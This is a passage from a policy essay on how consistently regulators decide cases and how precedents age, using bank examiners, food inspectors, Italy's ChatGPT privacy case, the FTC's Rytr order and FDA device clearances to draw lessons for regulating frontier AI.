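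A gap between two ratings of the same bank doesn't show which rating is right. Agarwal and colleagues blame lenient state examiners, because states with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and because banks with a wide gap were more likely to fail later. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation, because state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, and high unemployment can make banks fail whoever examines them. In its published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

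The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), formally replied to an early draft. Two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks at the time, so they were partly comparing their employer's examiners with the states'. This is a reason to be cautious about judging which examiners were too lenient, but it hardly explains why the same bank's rating depended on which of them examined it.

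The researchers also found that states with less money and fewer skilled staff were more lenient. They found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a later job in banking, was the cause. Honest officials could therefore apply similar AI laws quite differently. California's officials would be judging companies that are very important to the state's economy, and New York's new office will have to compete with those companies for engineers. A longer handbook might not make decisions much more consistent, since the bank examiners differed even though they had the same rules.

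### Pairs of inspectors in Seattle

In 2014 the health department for Seattle and King County randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to peer review. According to Notice & Comment's *Physician, Review Thyself!*, each of these inspectors spent one day a week for sixteen weeks with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations independently and then discussed their differences. The department used the disputed items to plan weekly training and write guidance.

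*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports that inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Ho also compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by inspectors who had and had not taken part in peer review. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to reduce the variation between them. According to Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. King County has since made peer review standard practice.

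Because the department assigned inspectors at random, this is strong evidence that an agency can make its own officials more consistent. The trial was not designed to measure illness among diners, so it does not show that fewer fell ill. The method also gives a regulator an easy way to choose which cases to publish. It can pick those on which two experienced officials disagree, since firms are probably unsure about them too.

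### Assessing the same AI model twice

A regulator could give two officials the same file on an AI model, containing the developer's test results, a description of the safeguards and the developer's argument for release, and have each write a decision alone. Comparing only whether they approved the release would tell the regulator little about their consistency. If each official approves 90% of all files, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

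Statisticians correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the officials agree on 85% of files and chance alone would produce 82%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An agency could therefore report 85% agreement when its officials agreed about which models were dangerous only slightly more often than chance would predict.

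The more useful comparison is between the steps in their reasoning:

- which dangerous abilities the developer should have tested for
- whether the testers tried hard enough to bring those abilities out
- how much protection each safeguard adds
- what the developer still has to do
- which fact, if it had been different, would have changed the decision

Two officials might approve a launch for different reasons, one because the model is weak and the other because its safeguards are strong. They would probably disagree about the next, more capable model. A published decision that recorded only one official's reasons would mislead its readers.

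Frontier AI regulators would have too few cases to measure precisely how often officials disagree. If four developers each submitted three models a year and officials disagreed about six of the 12, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. Regulators could also give officials old files with one fact changed. For example, some officials could judge OpenAI's July 2026 hacking tests with the warning signs from May in the file, and others without them. If both groups reached the same decision, the warning signs probably mattered less to the officials than they thought.

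Colleagues may also agree because they share a blind spot. A reviewer from another agency would help reveal it. The British and American institutes have already worked on the same models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested jointly.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Every EU country has an authority that enforces the same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed subscribers' billing details. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. No other European country had blocked the chatbot, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog's temporary block on ChatGPT*.

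In April the Italian authority announced its conditions for lifting the restriction (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and let people object, including people who had never used the service. It could no longer rely on its contract with users to justify training, and needed either consent or "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires a company to weigh its own purposes against people's rights. OpenAI also had to add an age gate at once and plan a proper age check.

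ChatGPT returned to Italy within weeks of being restricted there. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the restriction with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training. Other developers could also read the conditions, which therefore served as published case guidance long before the case ended.

The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, the authority found that OpenAI could not show it had settled on a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English, and people could not read it before entering their details. OpenAI had also reported the March 2023 breach to Ireland's authority but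 not to Italy's.

The Garante did not decide the most important question for other developers, whether legitimate interest justified training on people's data, and sent it to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings. The Garante kept the violations it considered finished by that date and passed the Irish authority those it considered continuing, such as false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers.

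A judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March. She held that Italy should have transferred the entire case to Ireland once OpenAI had a base there, because the Garante had not made a final decision by then. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Her reasoning in the €15 million case relied heavily on a non-binding 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The Board had written that changes of establishment "mainly" raise problems for continuing violations. The Garante took this to exclude violations that had already ended, but the judge thought "mainly" implied that they were covered too. She also objected that, on the Garante's reading, an authority would have to examine the merits of a violation before it knew whether it had the power to do so.

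*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, predicts that Ireland will take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland probably cannot, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, and that no authority could then punish that conduct. The analysis gives the example of DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU base. If DeepSeek had an EU base recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case might collapse.

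The judge's rule is easier to apply because it depends on a date instead of the nature of each violation. But it also lets a company influence who judges it, and perhaps whether it is judged at all. The authorities could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance who would finish a case if a company moved.

The annulment left other developers without a European precedent on ChatGPT's launch. By March 2026 no other EU authority had issued a final decision on the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, and the Garante had removed its own decision from its website. Copies of Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) survive elsewhere. A developer that had responded to the decision by documenting its legal basis before launch would still have acted sensibly, but it could not cite the decision as reliable law.

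### One opinion for every authority

While Italy was finishing its case, the authorities were trying to agree on how to judge AI models. In June 2024, Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts. It then asked the EDPB for a common view. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) reports that Ireland wanted Europe-wide harmonisation. The EDPB adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December, six weeks after Italy's decision and three days before the Garante published that decision.

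The first of the opinion's three questions is whether a trained model still contains personal data. The Board would treat a model as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, directly or through ordinary queries. National authorities have to judge this case by case.

The Board also decided that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes a three-step test. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. This confirmed that the legal ground OpenAI had chosen was available, but did not settle whether OpenAI had met the test.

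A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that the effect of unlawful training on a model's later use depends on the circumstances. If the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, its use may still be lawful. If another company deploys a model that still contains personal data, that company should check how the developer trained it.

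The opinion makes the authorities ask the same questions, but they can still reach different answers. Two authorities could apply the three-step test to the same scraped websites and disagree about whether people expected a company to train a model on those sites. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird, criticizes the repeated "case by case" wording and concludes that companies got only part of the practical help they wanted. The Board could provide more of that help by publishing examples in which several authorities judged the same facts.

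### Whether national sandboxes could compete by being lenient

The AI Act's sandboxes will create the same problem on a larger scale. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently, and uses the term "sandbox arbitrage" for companies' search for the most convenient authority. Governments have a motive to encourage this because an early and attractive sandbox may draw AI businesses.

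A sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules for companies or give them a presumption of compliance, which limits what they gain from a lenient one. Ahern thinks these limits, along with worries about confidentiality, may make sandboxes unattractive. But an authority short of applicants has more reason to be lenient. A lenient interpretation could also be valuable to participants, because the Act protects them from administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

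The bank study offers some evidence that firms respond to such differences. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' choices about which states to enter or move to were related to how lenient state examiners were compared with federal ones. An AI company might move more easily than a bank because it has no branches to leave behind, but a sandbox lasts only months and may not be worth moving for.

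The European Commission could borrow King County's method. Each year it could send every national authority the same made-up case file, perhaps on a recruitment tool with incomplete test records, and publish the answers side by side. Authorities would find it harder to hide a lenient interpretation, and companies would learn where the authorities disagreed.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose uses included drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement. According to the complaint, some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed not to offer any service dedicated to, or promoted for, writing consumer reviews or testimonials.

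The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also argued that offering such a tool was itself unfair. Under the statute, unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that under the first theory, makers of pencils, printers and televisions would also be breaking the law, since anyone can use these products to make a false advertisement. He warned that the FTC could turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers". The majority finalized the order on 16 December 2024, six days after Donald Trump named Ferguson the FTC's next chairman.

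In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its Rytr order. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* answers the original complaint point by point.

| Issue | The FTC's position in 2024 | The FTC's position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others deceive | Rytr supplied a tool that could produce deceptive reviews | The complaint did not show that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing, sold an inherently deceptive product, or had reason to know customers would break the law |
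| Injury to consumers | The tool could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy | The complaint did not show that anyone had published such a review, or that injury was likely |
| Benefits | The service had "no or de minimis legitimate use" | The complaint itself described honest uses, such as an editable first draft |

The objection about missing facts is strong. A person who asks for a thousand reviews of one restaurant probably intends to deceive, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew what its customers did with the reviews. However, the reversal was tested no more than the original settlement, because nobody had to argue for keeping the order. Rytr consented to the reversal and waived its right to a formal notice and reply, and the FTC announced that the two remaining commissioners had agreed.

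The FTC also said that the original order burdened a young industry. Other firms can't tell from the reversal which of the two reasons would have been enough by itself. If the weak complaint was decisive, the reversal helps anyone who makes a general-purpose tool. If the burden on innovation was decisive, the reversal may help only AI companies, and only while the White House has this policy.

Suppose a competitor had withdrawn its own review generator in January 2025, giving up $50,000 a month. By the time of the reversal it would have lost nearly $600,000, with no procedure for recovering the money. Its lawyers would have learned that a settlement can lose its value within about a year, and that a dissent by the next chairman deserves as much attention as the majority's reasons. The reversal would also have given them a more precise account than the original case did of when a toolmaker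 is responsible for its customers' lies. Setting aside the Rytr order did not change the general rule against fake reviews that the FTC had separately issued in 2024.

The change of administration did not undo every AI case from that period. On the day it announced the Rytr complaint, the FTC also announced a settlement with DoNotPay over exaggerated claims for its "robot lawyer". All five commissioners supported the settlement, and the 2025 order cites DoNotPay with approval. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes further cases about false claims for AI products, including one against Air AI that settled with an $18 million judgment. Companies could have predicted fairly well from the commissioners' votes which precedents would survive a change of administration.

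### When an agency departs from its own guidance

American courts offer some protection to a firm that followed an agency's earlier statements, but less than many firms would expect. The leading recent case is about e-cigarettes. US law requires companies to get the FDA's permission before selling a new tobacco product. The FDA published guidance on what applications should contain, and then refused permission for flavoured liquids made by two companies, one of them Wages and White Lion.

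The companies complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. The agency had suggested that they might not need long-term studies, but then faulted them for lacking strong evidence that flavoured products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones. The Fifth Circuit agreed and called the change a "surprise switcheroo", according to National Law Review.

The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). An agency may change its policy if it gives a reasoned explanation, and it should recognise the change and consider whether people seriously relied on the old policy. But the Court first asks whether the agency changed its position at all. In this case, the Court found that the FDA had never promised that any particular kind of evidence would be enough, so the refusals were consistent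 with the guidance.

The FDA had asked for plans to keep the products away from young people but then did not evaluate them. The Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether this mistake could be harmless, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) explains. The Court also declined to decide whether the FDA should have set its standards through rulemaking, an omission that Pacific Legal Foundation's *Regulation by Adjudication* (2026) treats as unfortunate.

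Justice Samuel Alito added that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). That weakens the position of a developer that reads a published case mainly as a sign of what officials will tolerate. If a company launched a review generator because of the Rytr reversal and a later FTC returned to its earlier theory, the company would struggle to argue that it had relied on more than an expectation about enforcement.

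The ruling also gives agencies a reason to write vaguely, because an agency that fills its guidance with qualifications can more easily deny later that it changed its position. Yet in *Wyndham* the FTC's clearer complaints helped it show that companies had fair warning. An AI regulator can resolve this conflict by stating its current view clearly and saying separately what will happen to firms that followed that view if it changes.

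### Making old cases safe to use

Firms first need to find the cases and check whether they are still valid. Since the 1870s, American lawyers have used citators, indexes that show whether later courts followed or overruled a decision. A regulator could build one for AI cases. A search for "review generator" would then return the Rytr complaint, the dissents and the reversal together. Italy's ChatGPT decision would also appear, marked as annulled for lack of competence, which is more useful to a firm than finding no record of it.

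The EDPB keeps a public register of final one-stop-shop decisions, but Italy's decision was made outside that system. A collection that omits decisions reached by unusual routes will miss some of the most instructive disagreements.

Agencies should also state which facts decided each case, preferably by saying what would have changed the result. If the FTC had written in 2024 that it would have dropped the case against Rytr had the company limited subscribers to a few reviews a day, competitors could have considered a limit instead of withdrawing their review generators. That statement would also have exposed the weakness in the complaint, because someone would have asked how the FTC knew that heavy users were publishing the reviews they generated.

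When officials depart from an earlier case, they should name it and explain whether the facts differ or they now think the case was wrong. The FTC did this thoroughly for Rytr. Officials who ignore an awkward precedent leave firms to guess whether it still applies.

Protection for firms that relied on earlier guidance is harder to design. A regulator could promise not to penalise a firm for conduct that closely matched a published case, provided the firm kept a record of the comparison and did not know of a danger that the regulator had missed. If the regulator later changed its view, the firm would have to change its practice but would not be penalised for its earlier conduct. The AI Act's protection from fines covers companies inside a sandbox, but not competitors that read the exit report and do the same thing. Extending it to those competitors would make exit reports much more valuable,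 but officials would have to check how closely each competitor's conduct matched the report.

Such a promise should never let a dangerous system keep running. If a regulator had accepted unmonitored hacking tests in May 2026, it would have had to withdraw that acceptance after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It could still have chosen not to fine a developer that had relied on the acceptance when running tests in June. The promise also can't help a firm that gave up a product because a case seemed to forbid it, as the imaginary competitor did after Rytr. That firm needed the original decision to be better reasoned.

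### Differences that reflect learning

Supervisors who treat every difference between decisions as a fault will have trouble correcting their mistakes. Monitoring that looked adequate for a chatbot in 2023 may be inadequate for agents that can break into other companies' computers, so a regulator may need to decide the two cases differently. Agencies can also learn from one another's experiments. Italy's 2023 restriction on ChatGPT was inconsistent with the rest of Europe, but it showed other authorities how quickly OpenAI could add an opt-out.

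The circumstances often show whether decisions differ because officials learned something new or because different officials made them. King County's inspectors visited the same kitchens at the same time, so newer evidence could not explain their disagreements. The bank ratings fell and rose as examiners rotated. If officials were learning, their decisions should move in the same direction after new evidence appeared, whoever was deciding. A regulator could check this by comparing its decisions by date and by official.

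Rytr is harder to classify because a new FTC majority reversed the decision without new evidence about what subscribers did with their reviews. The majority had a reasonable legal argument, but Ferguson had already made most of it in September 2024, when he was outvoted. The reversal may have corrected an error, but it happened because an election had changed who held the majority.

Variation is also a bigger problem when companies cannot adapt to each place. A restaurant has to satisfy only its local inspector, but an AI developer usually releases one model across the country. If California accepted the developer's tests and New York required more, the developer would probably meet New York's standard everywhere. The states would then learn little about which approach worked better, because no developer would be following the more lenient one.

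## Ossification: slow rules and precedents that outlive the technology

American scholars of administrative law use "ossification" to describe how procedural requirements and court review have slowed rulemaking. If rules take too long to write, an agency has a reason to rely on cases and guidance even where a rule would work better. But published cases can also ossify, so an AI regulator that uses them to avoid slow rulemaking might find firms and officials still following decisions about technology that no longer exists.

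### From car safety rules to recalls

*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) makes the classic argument about slow rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most US agencies, requires little beyond notice, comment and a "concise general statement" of the agency's reasons. But in the 1970s, under what lawyers call "hard look" review, judges began requiring agencies to explain their choices in detail, consider alternatives and answer every important comment. Presidents and Congress also required economic analyses. A company that dislikes a proposal can now hire consultants to attack every detail, and the agency has to answer every attack because it can't tell which one a judge will take seriously.

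McGarity expected agencies to write fewer rules, take longer over them, abandon more of them, and make policy in other ways, including guidance documents and individual cases.

US car safety is the best-known example. In 1966, Congress created the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly to write rules that would force manufacturers to develop safer technology. Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including challenges to its most ambitious ones, on antilock brakes and on automatic restraints such as airbags. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but these rules were meant to require technology that manufacturers were not yet using, and the statute let manufacturers sue before anyone had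 tried to comply.

Judges were much more willing to uphold NHTSA's recalls than its rules. The agency only had to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times. It did not have to prove what caused the failures or that anyone had been hurt. The number of vehicles recalled under its supervision rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major rules.

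With the switch to recalls, regulators probably gave up a good deal of safety. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, investigators attributed only 130, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than a defect. A recall can replace a faulty part, but it doesn't protect a driver who makes a mistake in a car that works as designed. Mashaw and Harfst cite an estimate from one economic model that recalling a type of car reduces its accidents by about 10%, but they consider the overall benefits of recalls unproven.

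An AI regulator that relied entirely on cases would have a similar blind spot. In the hypothetical decision about OpenAI's hacking tests, officials could fault the company for not running monitoring software it already owned, but they would find it much harder to fault a company for lacking a safeguard that nobody had invented.

It is less clear that court review caused the switch from rulemaking to recalls. After judges threw out part of NHTSA's first rule on automatic restraints, manufacturers fitted 1974 models with a device that stopped the engine from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the agency from requiring it. Mashaw and Harfst find so many causes for the lull in rulemaking from 1987 to 2002 that they call it "massively over-determined". The White House delayed proposals, presidents appointed leaders with little interest in the agency's mission,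 and one powerful committee chairman blocked bills that would have revived rulemaking. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support the claim that rulemaking had collapsed and recalls had surged.

NHTSA has since returned to writing rules, usually on Congress's orders, but the new ones mostly require technology that manufacturers were already installing, such as electronic stability control. Manufacturers have little reason to sue over such rules, but the rules may also achieve little.

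### Counting rules and guidance

Testing whether rulemaking in general has stalled requires evidence from beyond the few agencies known for their troubles. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every proposed rule they could find from the US Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990, nearly 2,800 in all. The department regulates matters as varied as endangered species, mining and national parks. They compared the years through 1975 with the later years, when ossification had supposedly set in.

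| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | about 89% | about 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and did not visibly resort to press releases, internal orders or published decisions instead. Of McGarity's four predictions, only delay came true. Yackee and Yackee think the public benefited in return, because officials began to explain their decisions. In a typical rule from 1959, the department said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

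They also describe William Jordan's study of 61 cases in which a federal appeals court sent a rule back to the agency between 1985 and 1995. In all but five, the agency later recovered at least part of what it had wanted.

These studies are also incomplete. Yackee and Yackee measure from the date an agency publishes its proposal, which leaves out the years of preparation beforehand and any rules the agency was too discouraged to propose. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, took about two and a half years to turn its 2013 proposal on silica dust into a final rule, but it had put the subject on its agenda in 1997.

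McGarity concedes in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013) that the process works reasonably well for ordinary rules, and limits his claim to "high stakes" rules, where companies will spend heavily to fight, or where an agency is starting a new programme or setting an important precedent. This narrower claim is harder to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a rule that passed easily was not high-stakes. It is also more relevant here, since a first set of binding rules for frontier AI would fit every part of his description. The Interior Department's record with fishing seasons is weak evidence that such rules would pass smoothly.

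The related charge that agencies use guidance to avoid rulemaking is more popular than the data justify. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere*, used lists that the White House had required agencies to publish. In August 2008 the agencies had 723 significant guidance documents (roughly, those with large economic effects or new policy) in effect. The same agencies had issued 9,338 significant rules since 1993, or about 13 for every guidance document.

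Raso also checked whether officials at five agencies used guidance as a shortcut around rulemaking. If they did, they should have relied on it more as a president's time ran out. Instead, the ratio of guidance to rules peaked at 11.4 in a president's third year and fell to 2.3 in the eighth, though only one presidency in his data lasted that long. Agencies that faced more lawsuits or congressional hearings did not use relatively more guidance either.

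That is decent evidence against wholesale evasion, but the count of significant documents leaves out the FDA, a heavy user of guidance, and independent agencies such as the FTC. It also compares the guidance still in force on one day with 15 years of new rules. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* gives newer totals of over 73,000 federal guidance documents in 2020 and almost 110,000 two years later, but these don't show how many of the documents replaced a rule.

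### Why the FTC has no AI rules

The FTC has to follow a more demanding rulemaking procedure than most agencies, so if procedure leads any agency to rely on cases instead of rules, it should be the FTC. Lubbers (2016), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, describes the process as close to a trial. Under a 1975 statute, before the FTC can issue a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must offer a hearing at which participants may be able to question witnesses on disputed facts. In 1980 Congress added a round of public notice at the start and an economic analysis of larger rules. Since 1994 the FTC has also needed reason to believe that a practice is widespread before it proposes a rule.

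McGarity names the FTC as an agency that makes policy through enforcement because rulemaking is so hard. The FTC has recently shown that it can complete a rule, though. It announced its plan for a rule against fake reviews in October 2022 and finished the rule 22 months later, in August 2024. It also spent five years on a rule on cancelling subscriptions, but a federal appeals court threw that rule out in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a preliminary economic analysis.

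In January 2026 Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said of its plans for new rules that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). In his March *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), he supported narrow rules that rest on strong evidence and address a clearly defined market failure. He announced that the FTC was starting work on two possible rules, one on hidden fees in rental housing and the other on subscriptions.

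The same officials, under the same procedure, were willing to start again on subscriptions eight months after losing in court, but not to start on AI. Mufarrige said the FTC wanted to promote American AI and reassure the industry that it would no longer burden lawful innovation. He did not blame procedure. Policy therefore explains the absence of AI rules in 2026 much better than ossification does.

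Procedure may still matter, because a new AI practice is harder to show to be widespread than an old complaint such as hidden rental fees. Many AI cases also need no new rule. The ordinary law against deception already covers the FTC's allegation that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was right only 53% of the time in the company's own tests on non-academic writing. The FTC has also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to answer questions for a study of chatbots that act as companions to children. A future commission could use the findings to justify a rule, but would then probably need about two years, or half a presidential term, to finish it.

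Slow procedure also makes rules harder for the next administration to repeal. The White House budget office complains about ossification in *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo on speeding up the removal of rules. The FTC could set aside its Rytr order without new public comment, but it could not have repealed the fake reviews rule so easily. A company deciding whether to invest in compliance might therefore reasonably prefer a rule to an order.

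### How medical devices inherit approval

Agencies tend to leave old guidance unchanged. Raso's table shows that the Bush administration had revised 103 of 723 significant guidance documents, or 14%, by August 2008, though his text gives 11.8%. The Department of Transportation accounted for 69 of those revisions, and all the other agencies together had revised fewer than 6% of their documents. Raso reads this as a sign that the documents were not very political, since a new administration would have rewritten them if they were. Agencies may also not have got round to revising them.

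Medical devices show what can happen when an approval becomes the standard for the next one. Most new devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove from scratch that its device is safe and effective. It has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which the FDA calls a predicate. The comparison works like this:

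1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate and shows that its own device has the same intended use.
2. If the technology is also the same, the two devices are usually equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If it does, the device fails the comparison.
4. If it doesn't, the manufacturer supplies test results to show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.
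5. Once the FDA clears the device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate.

Each step in such a chain can be sensible even if nobody would have approved the end result. In a hypothetical case, the first device detects 90% of cases of a disease, and officials treat a difference of two percentage points from the previous device as too small to matter. The fifth descendant could then detect only 80%. The standard set by a published case could weaken in the same way if each developer compared its safeguards only with those of the last developer to satisfy the regulator.

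The most notorious chain led to a metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010, after many patients needed further surgery. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg's 2013 article, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant back to 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices had failed in patients but still served as precedents for later ones.

By July 2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200, and all but a few per cent had come through 510(k). In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced those cleared between 2019 and 2021 back to their predicates, the earlier devices on which their clearance relied. More than a third had an immediate predicate that used no AI. In radiology, the software's task often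 changed along the chain of predicates, so a program that looks for one condition could have been cleared on the basis of a program that looked for another.

The researchers considered this a safety concern but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at recalls of AI devices more broadly. Of 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. This suggests weak testing before sale, but it doesn't show that long chains were to blame, because the study did not compare devices with long and short ancestries.

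The procedure includes a partial remedy. If a device of low or moderate risk has no suitable predicate, the FDA can examine it on its own merits and write down the conditions that later devices of that type must meet. It did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, after a trial with 900 patients. When a rival product, EyeArt, won clearance in 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR, it had to meet those conditions too. Because later devices must meet fixed conditions as well as resemble a predicate, they can't drift as far from the original device.

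### How quickly an AI precedent ages

AI systems change much faster than hip joints, which do the same job in every decade. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year (12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings). The table applies that rate to the time regulators have taken over earlier work.

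| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over that period |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest answer from the British AI and Digital Hub | 169 days | about 3 times |
| Interior Department rule that took 200 days | 200 days | about 3.5 times |
| Snap's My AI, from first launch to the regulator's published reasons | 478 days | about 21 times |
| FTC rule on fake reviews, from first announcement to final text | 22 months | about 69 times |

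The last two rows aren't forecasts, because the trend may not hold for that long. Publishing a case is quicker than writing a rule, but even the fastest of these processes would produce guidance about models that the leading developers had already surpassed.

The time horizon measures capability, not risk. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can finish ones ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. The danger also depends on what the developer lets the model access, how good the safeguards are and who is using it. Risk can stay flat for a while and then jump, for instance when a model first becomes able to carry out a network intrusion from start to finish. A regulator can take the tenfold figure as a warning that a model released this year may have little in common with the one in last year's decision, but can't use it to work out how much stricter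 to be.

How much that matters depends on the decision's terms. Suppose a regulator decides that developers may run hacking tests without live monitoring if the model's time horizon is under 20 hours, when the best models reach 10. The leading developer would pass that limit in 3.6 months. A 40-hour limit would last 7.2 months, and a 100-hour limit about a year. A higher limit lasts longer only because it covers models that the regulator has never seen.

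Suppose the regulator decides instead that a developer must monitor any test in which a model could reach outside systems, and must stop the test if staff can't explain an alert. That norm doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so it should stay useful for years. The same goes for the main lesson of the Snap decision, that a company offering a chatbot to teenagers must assess the risks to them specifically.

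Process norms also age, but more slowly. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert may be fine while agents need hours to do real damage, but it would be far too long if they needed five minutes. A process can also continue after it has stopped being useful, with staff completing the same form about a system it no longer fits.

### Keeping old cases from misleading people

The simplest remedy is to give each decision an expiry date, after which it no longer counts as guidance. A regulator that set a one-year limit on its AI decisions would at least have to review them. Temporary measures have a discouraging record, though. US agencies sometimes issue "interim final" rules, which take effect immediately and are supposed to be replaced by permanent rules after public comment. McGarity reports that these rules tend to become permanent without the agency completing that process.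 So a decision should lapse automatically unless officials renew it.

Letting decisions expire works for permissions but could be dangerous for duties. When a decision that accepted unmonitored tests expires, developers go back to being careful, but when one that required monitoring expires, they may switch the monitoring off. A duty should continue until the regulator replaces it or something better makes it unnecessary. The FTC's 2025 settlement with Disney over children's videos on YouTube includes a duty that can end in the second way. Disney must check that it has labelled each video correctly, but Mufarrige explains that it can stop if YouTube introduces age verification that makes the checks unnecessary.

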